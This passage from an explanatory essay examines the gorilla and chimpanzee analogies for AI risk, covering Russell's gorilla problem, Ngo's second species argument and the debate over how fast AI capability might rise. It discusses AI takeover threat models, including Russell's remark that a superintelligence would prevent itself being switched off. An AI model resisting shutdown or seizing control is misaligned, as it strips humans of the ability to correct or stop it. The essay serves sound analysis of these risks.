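The stories about ants don't explain where the stronger party, such as Hawking's dam builder, came from, and the ants had no part in its origin. The gorilla comparison does include an explanation, because humans and gorillas descend from the same apes. The weaker party's loss is also different. Hawking's ants drown, while gorillas survive in forests whose future people decide.

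### From Bostrom's sentence to Russell's term

The best-known early version is in the preface to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that humans owe their dominance to a modest advantage in general intelligence, which let them develop language, technology and complex societies. If machines surpassed us in general intelligence, they could become very powerful too. He writes that the fate of gorillas now "depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and concludes that our fate would depend on what the superintelligence did.

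Bostrom claims in this passage that we would depend on the machine, but he does not write that it would harm us, and other people have filled that gap in different ways. An online catalogue's abstract of the book replaces "very powerful" with "extremely powerful, possibly beyond our control". The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2014) took the passage to mean that gorillas survive through our goodwill. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker, describes the fear that "a smarter competitor" will outmatch humanity. Bostrom's sentence is consistent with dependence on either a protector or a competitor, which are very different situations.

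Russell was probably not the first to use gorillas in this way. In *The last invention*, a post on Rough Type, the writer Nicholas Carr quotes an article that invites readers to "ask gorillas how it feels to compete for resources with the most intelligent species". The passage seems to come from a 2012 article by the philosopher Huw Price and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who add that human hostility is not, on the whole, why gorillas are dying out. Before the quotation, Carr had begun to take comfort in the idea of an indifferent AI, since the universe is indifferent to us "and we're doing okay". Price and Tallinn use gorillas to make the same point Hawking makes with ants, that a more intelligent species can do harm without being hostile.

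Russell (2017) named the gorilla problem in an April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, describing it as the problem of "creating something more intelligent than your own species". He imagines gorillas meeting to discuss whether their ancestors were right to do this, and concluding that it was a terrible idea because their species is in dire straits. He says that the only way to deal with the queasy feeling this causes is to stop doing AI, and that as an AI researcher he is "not having that".

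Two years later, in *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) redefined the problem as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. In the talk, the problem is creating the machine at all, so the only solution is not to create it. The book's definition leaves room for people to build the machine and stay in control. This fits Russell's view that a ban on general-purpose AI would give up enormous benefits and be very hard to enforce, since much of the progress happens on whiteboards and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. He writes that if a ban is the only solution to the gorilla problem, "it isn't going to be solved".

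### Creating one's own successor

The idea that people might create whatever displaces them is much older than Bostrom's book. Russell traces it to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which the opponents of machinery ask whether people are "creating our successors in the supremacy of the earth". They fear that humans will rank no higher beside the machines than "the beasts of the field" rank beside humans. The novel appeared 26 years before Wells's story of invading Martians, and it already contained both the animal comparison and the idea of a successor that humans build themselves.

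This difference matters to Russell, who also compares superintelligence to an alien invasion. He imagines an alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity sending back an out-of-office reply. But he notes that AI, unlike aliens, is something "over which we have some say".

Russell writes that gorillas' ancestors created the human lineage around ten million years ago, "accidentally, to be sure". Those apes were also our ancestors, so gorillas are our cousins and did not create us. The apes that started the human line never suffered for it, unlike today's gorillas, who had no part in starting it. With AI, the people who build the machine might live to regret it, which gives them a reason to be careful.

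Some people are comforted by the idea that machines will succeed humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to "unhuman superminds" whose affairs would be to human concerns what ours are to those of bacteria. Russell calls this attitude resignation and thinks it is probably the worst response to the problem. He objects that value, for humans, depends mainly on conscious experience, so a universe full of brilliant machines might contain nothing of value if none of them were conscious. The gorilla comparison suggests another objection to Moravec's view, since gorillas gain very little from being related to humans.

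### Supremacy and autonomy

Humans could lose one of the two things in Russell's definition, supremacy and autonomy, without losing the other. Luxembourg does not dominate other countries, but it runs its own schools and courts. Humans could similarly lose their supremacy and still govern themselves, if the machines allowed it.

Humans could also remain the dominant species in name while losing their autonomy. Russell describes a future in which people let machines manage civilisation and gradually grow feebler themselves. The machines might still do everything people asked, but after a few generations nobody would know how to run a power station or a hospital, and people would depend on the machines as a small child depends on his parents.

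Gorillas are a better example of lost autonomy than of lost supremacy, because they never ruled over other species. Russell writes that they have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". This would be true even if people treated them very well. A builder who cared enough about Hawking's ants would move the anthill, but a gorilla in a well-guarded park still depends on a government that could cut the park's budget.

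Whether this should bother someone depends partly on their values. A person who wants only comfort and safety may think a reliably kind superintelligence solves the gorilla problem, but it would solve only half the problem for someone who wants humans to decide their own future.

### The second species argument

The gorilla problem is a question about whether people can keep control, and an argument that they will lose it needs premises. *The Economist* came close to naming that argument when it ended its review of Bostrom's book with a remark about "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth", as Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, recalls. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called it the "second species" argument and noted that Russell's gorilla problem is another name for it. Ngo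 claims that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

Grace and two colleagues set out another version, along with objections to it, in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster.) In outline, it runs:

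1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" surpasses us in those abilities, we will no longer control what happens next, and most of what could have made the future good will be lost.
3. AI will be that species.

The AI Impacts version depends far more on the comparison with animals, because its prediction about humans is an inference from what happened to other species. Showing that humans came to dominate for a reason other than intelligence, such as their culture, would remove the basis for that inference. Ngo uses human dominance to introduce his argument and then defends each premise on other grounds, so the same finding would weaken his case much less.

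The AI Impacts version also has no premise about what the AI would want. Without one, it is hard to see why the future would lose most of its value, since humans might lose control to something that looked after them. Russell avoids this difficulty by drawing a more modest conclusion. He argues that intelligence gives us power over other species and that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so we will face "the problem of retaining power, forever", over things more powerful than us. His argument can leave open whether people will solve that problem.

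### What gorillas can and cannot support

The history of apes slightly supports the claim that people will build AIs more intelligent than themselves. No ape ten million years ago was as intelligent as a modern human, and evolution then produced humans without any plan. A less intelligent lineage can therefore give rise to a more intelligent one, though this does not show whether engineers can do the same with computers. In his conclusion, Ngo is more confident that people will build such AIs than he is of his other three premises.

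Ngo is least confident that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals, and the gorilla comparison doesn't support this claim. Humans inherited strong desires from ancestors who survived because they had them. Ngo writes that human success came from "our relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as from intelligence. An equally intelligent ape without that drive might have achieved little. Ngo expects AIs to have goals because many kinds of training reward a system for pursuing them, and he thinks these goals will sometimes grow in scope in new situations. He admits that he may be relying too much on anthropomorphism, or assuming that other things are like people, but he is not sure how to reason about generally intelligent systems without it.

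The animal case is also weak evidence of AI misalignment. Humans and gorillas want different things, but nobody tried to make early humans care about gorillas, so their history cannot show how often such an attempt would fail. Ngo expects failure because human desires are complex and nuanced, while the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has given a different reason to expect conflict. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he writes that two species will fight if they "both want the same thing and only one can have it". He means that both would want to be the dominant species. He proposes that humans and machines merge into one team. But Altman assumes that a machine would seek dominance, whereas gorillas never sought it and did not lose to humans in a contest for it.

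AI Impacts also objects that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term. A calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but does not dominate people. Russell includes a similar remark about calculators in a list of arguments that "hardly merit refutation", but he is dismissing the claim that AI must be safe because calculators are. AI Impacts is asking which abilities a machine would need to dominate people. The gorilla comparison cannot settle this, because humans surpass gorillas at so many useful things at once. Ngo answers that AIs will surpass us at the kinds of tasks by which we keep control of the world. This meets the objection, but anyone who accepts it has already accepted most of what is in dispute.

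All four of Ngo's premises must hold for his conclusion, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Ngo ranks these terms but doesn't put numbers on them. Suppose someone who shares his ranking gives them 90%, 60%, 70% and 80%, in the order of the formula. Each premise then looks more likely than not, but the chance that all four hold is only about 30%, which would still be an alarming probability of losing humanity's future.

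### Carlsmith's two sentences

In *Gentleness and the artificial other* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to a single premise, that artificial general intelligences would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. His conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, an example that draws out a judgement without proving it. He uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk from AI.

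The comparison is fairly defensible when used this way. It is reasonable to fear a more powerful species before knowing what it wants, just as it is reasonable to be nervous when a stranger has the only key to your house. But a listener would be wrong to conclude from two sentences that disaster is likely.

Ngo similarly distinguishes how probable the argument's conclusion is from how seriously people should take it. Using Russell's alien analogy, he argues that if aliens sent a message saying they would land within a century, people might doubt that the message was real or that the aliens were hostile, but they should still put a great deal of effort into preparing. However, if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%, he thinks the argument would probably contain some basic confusion, which researchers should clear up before doing anything else.

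### One modern human in the Stone Age

Even a large advantage in ability may not be enough to take control. Ngo very much doubts that a modern human sent back to the Stone Age with nothing but modern knowledge could take over the world. Such a person would know about germs, steel and gunpowder, but he would need miners and smiths to make a rifle. In the meantime, he would have to persuade people whose language he could not speak to feed him, and they could kill him in his sleep.

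The example separates being more capable from being in control, which the gorilla comparison tends to treat as the same thing. Humans did gain control over gorillas, but it took millions of years and a great many humans, and for most of that time a gorilla would have had no reason to notice. The comparison therefore cannot show whether an AI could turn greater ability into control within a few years, against people who were watching for it.

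According to Ngo, that would depend on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what AI systems are doing, how tightly people restrict those systems, and how well people cooperate politically and economically. The time traveller is also an imperfect stand-in for an AI because he is alone, whereas people could run many copies of the same system, and Ngo expects such copies to learn from one another. A million modern people arriving in the Stone Age with their tools would be a much more serious matter.

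Sceptics doubt that any AI system would have the range of skills needed to take over the world. *The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues against AI doom, led to an exchange on this point. One participant thought that taking over the world had much in common with running a multinational corporation, which people will want AIs to be able to do. A sceptic replied that an AI attempting a takeover would have to be close to the best at everything from security to engineering, which was very unlikely because hardly any human comes close to that.

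The reply is weaker for machines than for people. A person has perhaps forty working years and must choose what to be good at, while Russell expects machines to read everything humans have ever written soon after they learn to read with understanding. But broad knowledge alone would not be enough for a machine to conquer others, just as it would not be enough for the time traveller.

Russell is less patient with the idea that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off. He says a superintelligent system would already have thought of this and taken steps to prevent it, so the plan is like trying to beat a champion Go program by "putting stones on the right squares". He is probably right about a machine that is already superintelligent and free to act. An alert operator might still stop a system that is not yet either, so a great deal depends on what people do during the transition.

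### Gorillas did not design humans

The most obvious objection to the gorilla comparison is that gorillas' ancestors had no say in what humans would be like, while people choose how to build AI. Bostrom raises this himself immediately after his sentence about gorillas, writing that humans have one advantage because "we get to build the stuff".

Russell's answer to the gorilla problem depends on using this advantage to change what machines are designed to do. In his TED talk, he proposes a machine whose only objective is to achieve what humans want, but which starts out uncertain what that is and learns mainly by observing human choices. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it lets her switch it off, and she knows whether the plan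 is good, she will stop a bad plan and allow a good one, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, unless it becomes certain that the plan is good. The calculation assumes that the owner judges correctly. Russell acknowledges that people often act against their own preferences, that they disagree with one another, and that a villain could build a machine without these safeguards.

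The objection is sound but limited. Nobody was trying to control the outcome for gorillas, so their history cannot show what would happen if somebody tried. It also gives us no reason to think that an attempt to control superintelligence would succeed.

How much control people have over an AI depends on how they build it. Russell describes people putting an objective into a machine, as one might type an address into a car's navigation system. Ngo argues that this description does not fit AIs that learn to do a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. In his view, researchers use the training objective to shape a system's motivations, but it does not specify what these will be. On this view, people who train AI have far more influence over it than gorillas' ancestors had over humans, but they may not get exactly what they wanted.

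The objection also depends on which people it refers to. A few competing companies and governments make most of the important decisions about advanced AI. A farmer in Bolivia has about as much influence over the design of the next system as a gorilla had over the evolution of the human brain. He could gain some if governments acted on behalf of people like him, an option gorillas never had. For now, the difference between humans and gorillas is much clearer for the people building AI than for most of the people they might endanger.

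### Butterick's longer history

The lawyer and typographer Matthew Butterick, in *Domination*, thinks Russell could have taken the comparison much further back. He argues that mutations have repeatedly produced species so successful that they gained dominion over the ones they came from, until another mutation turned "the dominator" into "the dominated". On this view, humans are only the latest dominant species, and another will eventually replace them.

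If Butterick were right, the second species argument would no longer rest on a single case. But he gives no examples, and the record does not fit his description very well. New species usually branch off and live alongside their relatives without dominating them. Dinosaurs kept mammals small for well over a hundred million years, and died out mainly because of an asteroid, not because of mammals. The microbes that began to release oxygen more than two billion years ago might be an example, since they probably poisoned many others.

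Those microbes had no intelligence, which fits Butterick's main point. He fears an entity that could turn him into a domesticated animal, and he asks why it would need to be intelligent to do that. Greater intelligence alone doesn't frighten him, since he says he meets cleverer people all the time in his work. He suggests defining artificial general intelligence as any synthetic intelligence that can dominate humans, and he expects it to be "brutally stupid". He imagines something like an advertising network that keeps people docile with treats and propaganda and has no feelings about them.

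Russell and Bostrom expect more intelligent machines to gain power because intelligence gave humans theirs. If domination doesn't require intelligence, a wider range of systems is worth worrying about, but we lose one reason to think that superintelligence in particular would dominate us. Greater intelligence would be a less reliable sign of danger, and people would need to watch for whatever else lets a system control them.

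Butterick also believes that such a system will emerge without anyone engineering it and will be everywhere before people notice, though he offers this as a layperson's guess. If he is right, humans would lose most of the advantage that Bostrom and Russell see in being the builders. But several companies are deliberately trying to build general-purpose AI, so they still have at least some of the choices that gorillas' ancestors never had.

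## Chimpanzees and the size of the capability gap

People who compare us to gorillas are mostly worried about control, while those who compare us to chimpanzees more often want to show how much more capable than us a machine could be. The best-known version of the chimpanzee comparison is a diagram.

### Yudkowsky's diagram

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that we deal only with other people in everyday life, so we picture a scale of intelligence that runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He finds this scale parochial. In lectures he often drew a longer one, which has a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and continues a long way to the right.

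The diagram illustrates two claims. The first is that the range of human intelligence is narrow, so the village idiot is far closer to Einstein than to a chimpanzee. The second is that intelligence far greater than Einstein's is possible. Either could be true without the other. Humans might all be similar in intelligence and near the upper limit, or they might differ enormously and still be far below it.

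Yudkowsky argues from brain anatomy that human intelligence spans a narrow range. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks Einstein had at most some minor genetic "engine tweaks". He adds that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart. The shared anatomy is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

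Yudkowsky's first argument that there is much room above human intelligence draws on science fiction. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He expected the right end to hold computers the size of Jupiter, which he had read about at the age of twelve. He admits that this is generalising from fiction. His better argument is that evolution fitted the human brain for chasing deer and arguing over the meat, not for physics. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing. He therefore compares Einstein's achievement to building the fastest car ever made out of Jello.

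Calculators show that he is right about arithmetic. It is harder to say how much better than Einstein a mind could be at physics, where progress also depends on experiments that take years to build. But it would be a strange coincidence if the first species able to do physics were also nearly as good at it as anything could be.

### What neuron counts show

Writers who want to suggest a large gap often use ants and chimpanzees interchangeably. Neuron counts give a rough idea of how different the two comparisons are.

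The average human brain has 86 billion neurons, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the gorilla at roughly 29 billion, about a third as many. Great apes also have brains about a third the size of ours. The chimpanzee figure in the table below is an estimate from brain size. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, found that other great apes fit the same relation between brain size and cell number as the rest of the primates.

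The usual figure of 250,000 neurons for an ant is a round number, not a careful count, and ant species differ. It is at least plausible, since Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted about 199,000 neurons in a fruit fly and between 218,000 and 226,000 in three kinds of mosquito.

| | Neurons | How many times more a human has |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 250,000 (popular figure) | 344,000 |
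| Chimpanzee | about 29 billion (estimate) | 3 |
| Gorilla | about 29 billion | 3 |

By this measure, the gap between humans and ants is more than 100,000 times as large as the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The uncertainty about ants' neuron counts hardly matters. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives a typical range for insects of 100,000 to a million brain cells, and a person would have 86,000 times as many neurons as even an ant with a million. Switching from chimpanzees to ants in the middle of an argument therefore makes the claimed gap far larger.

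The same arithmetic also shows that neuron counts are a poor measure of capability. A being with three times as many neurons as we have, which is roughly our ratio to chimpanzees, would have about 258 billion. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, yet elephants are not more capable than humans.

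Defenders of neuron counts can answer that 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, perhaps because of special demands on its senses and movement. The rest of its brain has only about 6 billion, whereas the human cerebral cortex alone has some 16 billion. So perhaps only neurons in the cortex should count. This may be right, but it means choosing which part of the brain to count after seeing that the elephant has more neurons in total.

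Counting only the neurons in the cortex also creates a problem for the claim that humans span a narrow range of intelligence. The review of the human brain describes three studies in which the number of cortical neurons varied between individuals by 100% or more. If that number measured intelligence, some people would be twice as intelligent as others, and the human range would look rather wide. The number is probably a poor guide to intelligence.

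Small animals are further evidence that what an animal can do depends on how its neurons connect and what it has learned, as well as on how many it has. A cockroach has about 1.2 million brain neurons and a worker honeybee about 810,000, yet biologists are more impressed by the honeybee's navigation and learning. Some wasps are about as small as an amoeba and have a few thousand brain cells or fewer, but they can fly, mate and search for hosts.

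### Similar brains and different performance

Many people also read a forecast into Yudkowsky's diagram. If the human range is narrow, an AI that took years to get from the chimpanzee's level to the village idiot's might pass Einstein almost at once. Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, gives a deliberately extreme example in which AI reaches mouse level in 2020, chimp level in 2030, the level of an average man on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day, which would leave nobody time to react.

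The forecast also depends on the premise that a small gap between two brains is a small gap for engineers to close. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that it need not be. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely crawl because something in them is broken. A hobbyist is building his own car, which is not quite as fast as the slowest in the yard. He would be foolish to expect it to reach hundreds of miles an hour soon after it reaches two. Repairing a broken fuel tank takes an afternoon because someone has already designed the rest of the car, but designing a rocket car from nothing took about two centuries.

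The least intelligent people may likewise have brains of much the same design as the most intelligent, but with more faults. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them slowly, so some people would carry more of them than others even if the human brain were very hard to improve. The similarity of human brains is therefore weak evidence of how long engineers would take to get from one level to the other. Grace's most extreme example is that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. She writes that AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, and that this was no sign it was about to overtake living humans.

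A reader replied that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, but said this was her point, since brains can differ in important ways that don't show in their structure. The reader also asked whether computers might quickly become better examples of the same design, as a repaired rocket car would. Grace thought this unlikely, because the most advanced AI is by definition the best anyone has built. She added that it would be odd for its makers to have an excellent design and only broken copies.

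She has removed a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but this doesn't mean it will cross slowly. To estimate the speed, one has to look at how machines have progressed at particular tasks.

Alexander had believed Yudkowsky, partly because of the board game Go. In 1997 the best Go program needed a large handicap to beat an eleven-year-old. No program beat a professional without a handicap until autumn 2015, but in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Then Alexander read Grace's research on a wider set of cases. Chess programs had taken about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and even Go programs had improved fairly gradually before the final leap.

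One of several explanations he considered is that human brains may be so specialised for other things that most people play chess with a tiny fraction of their brain's real power. He compared this to a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she must build one out of Minecraft blocks, and it will be slow however powerful the machine is. On this view, bad chess players are bad because they are running chess on the equivalent of Minecraft blocks, and people would differ this widely in ability only at tasks that evolution never prepared us for.

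Another explanation was that Yudkowsky had drawn his scale of intelligence wrongly. Alexander imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average man 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still much cleverer than any chimp, but the human range takes up most of the scale, so an AI could spend decades within it.

Real measurements don't settle which scale is right. Alexander turns to the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimps therefore score five times as high as mice, and humans three times as high as chimps, which makes the gap between mice and chimps larger. If the scores are subtracted instead, chimps are 2 points above mice and humans are 5 points above chimps, which makes the gap between chimps and humans larger. Alexander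 says he doesn't know which method to use.

Alexander also compares brain volumes. In one sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. Chimpanzee brains range from about 275 to 500, so the smallest human brain in the sample was about 550 cubic centimetres larger than the largest chimpanzee brain. Alexander calls the two differences about the same, which is a loose but defensible approximation. He adds that most mutations probably make a brain work worse without making it smaller.

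His conclusion is tentative and only partly reassuring. A wide range of human intelligence would give people more time while AI crossed it. But if evolution raised apes' intelligence so far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, much as anyone who can build a hydrogen bomb can build a bigger one by adding hydrogen.

### Vinding's chess ratings

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding quantifies the chess example using Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. An early beginner is rated about 300, and an "Expert" between 2000 and 2199. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible chess machine would reach about 3600.

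If a player has rating *R* and the opponent has rating *S*, the formula for the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For Carlsen against the perfect machine, the difference is 718 points, so E = 1 / (1 + 10^1.795), or about 1.6%. (Vinding rounds the difference to 700 and gives about 1.5%, though the formula makes it nearer 1.7%.)

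| Weaker player | Stronger player | Difference | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, 300 | Carlsen, 2882 | 2,582 | about 1 in 2.9 million |
| Expert, 2100 | Carlsen, 2882 | 782 | 1.1% |
| Carlsen, 2882 | Perfect machine, 3600 | 718 | 1.6% |

On these figures, the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and a perfect player. One would expect the opposite from Yudkowsky's diagram. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by then they had about a million times more computing power.

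The ceiling of 3600 is doubtful because leading chess programs already have ratings at or above that level on the lists that computer-chess enthusiasts keep. Those ratings come mainly from programs playing one another, so they aren't exactly comparable to human ratings. Vinding's main point would still hold with a ceiling of 4000, which would put Carlsen 1,118 points below perfection, much less than his distance from a beginner.

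The more serious problem is that performance in chess has a ceiling. Most experts believe that two perfect players would always draw. If so, a program that is already close to perfect cannot lose often, and no opponent can be rated far above it, however intelligent the opponent is. Similarly, a bright eight-year-old can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and after that a superintelligence could never beat her. This is because the game is simple, not because the child is near the limit of intelligence. Designing a vaccine or winning a war has no known ceiling of this kind, though either may have limits of its own.

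Elo ratings also have no natural zero, so including players who move pieces at random would make the human range look smaller beside the whole scale. And the decades computers needed partly reflect how the early programs worked. One commenter on Alexander's essay pointed out that these programs searched every line of play, so looking one move further ahead took many times more computing. The Go program that beat Lee Sedol had learned which moves were worth considering, and it broke the earlier trend.

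Vinding says that chess does not represent the full picture, but it is still good evidence against assuming that the human range must be tiny at every task. However, a gap that is small by Vinding's measure would be enough to decide a conflict that resembled chess. Carlsen may be closer to perfection than to a beginner, but with an expected score of 1.6% he could expect about three draws in a hundred games and would lose the rest.

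### Christiano on what evolution selected for

Even if chimpanzees are far less capable than humans, AI might cross a gap of that size gradually. The argument for a sudden jump is based on human evolution. Humans diverged from chimpanzees only a few million years ago and then became vastly more capable, far faster than at any earlier point in evolution, with brains about three times as large. AI capabilities might therefore also jump after a modest improvement.

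The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has given an influential answer, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for living well as chimpanzees, not for technology, science or passing on knowledge. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made them much better at all three, but that evolution did not favour. When circumstances changed and these abilities became advantageous, the abilities improved very quickly.

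Suppose a breeder selects dogs for speed for a hundred years, then for herding. Their herding may improve dramatically within a few generations. A neighbour who noticed only the herding would think something extraordinary had happened to the dogs, when what had mainly changed was the trait the breeder selected for.

AI companies, in contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful all along. Christiano concludes that AI will probably become more useful at a fairly steady pace, because people will make the simple improvements as they go, and that the sudden rise of humans "doesn't tell us much" about AI. He does not deny that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees, or that AI could become far more capable than humans.

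Yudkowsky replied in an exchange published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agrees that evolution did not select for technology, but he thinks this makes the case more alarming. Evolution selected human brains for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet those brains turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power stations. A small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain therefore opened up a huge number of new subjects at once. If such an addition exists for brains, engineers might come across something similar in AI.

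He also attacks the assumption that a slightly worse system will have only a slightly smaller effect. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our effect on the world, and points out that they have not built spaceships that get 10% of the way to the Moon. He accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance by setting aside the one relevant case because conditions were different, then relying on an intuition that progress is smooth.

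The accusation is partly fair. Christiano has shown why the chimpanzee case is weak evidence for a jump, but this doesn't establish that progress is steady. For that, he needs evidence from other technologies. Yudkowsky mentions only in passing that humans also needed some "added cognitive tech" that required no change in the brain. That addition may explain much of the capability gap, since people accumulated knowledge over generations and existed for a few hundred thousand years before building a nuclear power station.

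Ngo's view is between theirs. He asks whether people would be any better than evolution at noticing simple improvements, and is only 30% confident that they will continually pursue all the simple, powerful ones. Researchers neglected neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, for years after a discouraging book about them. People also train these networks without designing the details or understanding them well. If a training task rewards something slightly different from what the researchers wanted, a useful ability might go undeveloped for a long time and then appear suddenly, much as it did in our ancestors.

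A reader answered that some simple changes must have been able to improve chimpanzees, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise. The reader thinks the only open question is Ngo's, which is whether human designers would miss such changes. That seems right, and research on chimpanzees won't answer it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the related argument that training might produce something inside an AI that improves far faster than the training itself, as human culture advanced faster than evolution.

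Christiano uses "slow progress" to mean that the world economy will double within four years before it first doubles within one. Ngo notes that this is still much faster than any mainstream forecast. Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky is therefore narrower than it sounds. They disagree mainly about how much strange and visible change people would live through before superintelligence arrived, and so how much warning they would get.

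### Whether we could understand a superintelligence

Chimpanzees have no idea that politics and physics exist. People who use the comparison often mean that a superintelligence's affairs would be just as far beyond our understanding.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, was responding to a version of the comparison that used goldfish. He thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, not because we are so much cleverer. Humans can think abstractly, and they have sciences of mind and computation that apply to many possible minds, including much more capable ones. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He thinks a machine could be faster than us or have more memory, but could not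 have a higher kind of understanding.

Vinding calls the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans a "zero-to-one" difference. Chimpanzees have no physics, whereas ours predicts the motion of the planets very accurately. A later mind could improve the predictions, but the step from no physics to some physics can happen only once. He also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who considers a computer built around an entire star. No human could build one, but Naam points out that we can already calculate how much computing it could do and know that the speed of light would delay its messages to other stars, while chimpanzees know nothing comparable about us.

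This is a strong objection to the claim that we would be like chimpanzees in every respect. It is a weaker reason to feel safe, because understanding what kind of thing a mind is does not let us predict or match what it does. Anyone can learn the rules of chess and how a chess program works, and this is enough to know that the program will win, but not enough to predict how it will win or to stop it.

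Speed matters for the same reason. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do nearly three years' thinking in a day. A patient may be capable of learning cancer medicine, but if she must choose a treatment within days, she will have to trust her doctor. Similarly, people might be able to understand each of a superintelligence's plans given enough years, but it could have carried out all of them before they understood the first.

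Memory raises a similar difficulty for Deutsch's view, which requires people to overcome the limits of their own memory with paper and computers. They can do this, but looking things up is slow, and someone who knows only one field can't see its connections to another. A company can also run many copies of a program at once, without rest, which it can't do with a brilliant engineer. Together, these advantages might leave humans unable to compete, even though none of them would be a new kind of understanding.

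Deutsch's supporters can correctly answer that humans would have fast computers and large memories too. These would help most if people had them before they needed them, and would help only the people who had them. So universality may mean that humans need not be left behind for ever, but it doesn't show that they will keep up.

### Contests without a ranking

These disputes about distance all assume that there is a distance to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that any single scale of intelligence is an arbitrary choice. They compare the usual picture of AI's progress to climbing a mountain, where climbers may take different paths but must all pass the three-quarter mark before they reach the summit. They argue that intelligence has no well-defined summit and no three-quarter mark.

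Chimpanzees do not rank below humans at every task. According to Vinding, they have better working memory than humans and can beat people at some video games, including ones with complicated mazes. To rank humans higher overall, we have to judge that language and engineering matter more than remembering where things were on a screen. Almost everyone would agree, but the ranking then depends on our opinion of the tasks.

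If one being is better than another at everything, we can rank them without deciding how much each ability counts. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would come close to this, and would rank above us on almost any sensible scale. The lack of a single scale therefore does not make superintelligence meaningless, though it undermines precise claims about the size of the gap.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system is the most likely outcome. They expect AI to remain weaker than humans in some ways for as long as it is built differently from us. They draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI that is superhuman at some things and well below us at others "savant systems". Schneider warns that people waiting for an AI that behaves like a normal human, as a sign that superintelligence is next, may never see such an AI.

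Odd mistakes are poor evidence that a system is harmless. Researchers can make an image-recognition program misidentify what a photograph shows by changing the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. If intelligence were a single quantity, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle might prove that the program was far less intelligent than we are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without showing that humans are stupid. They also argue that a program's high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of what else it can do.

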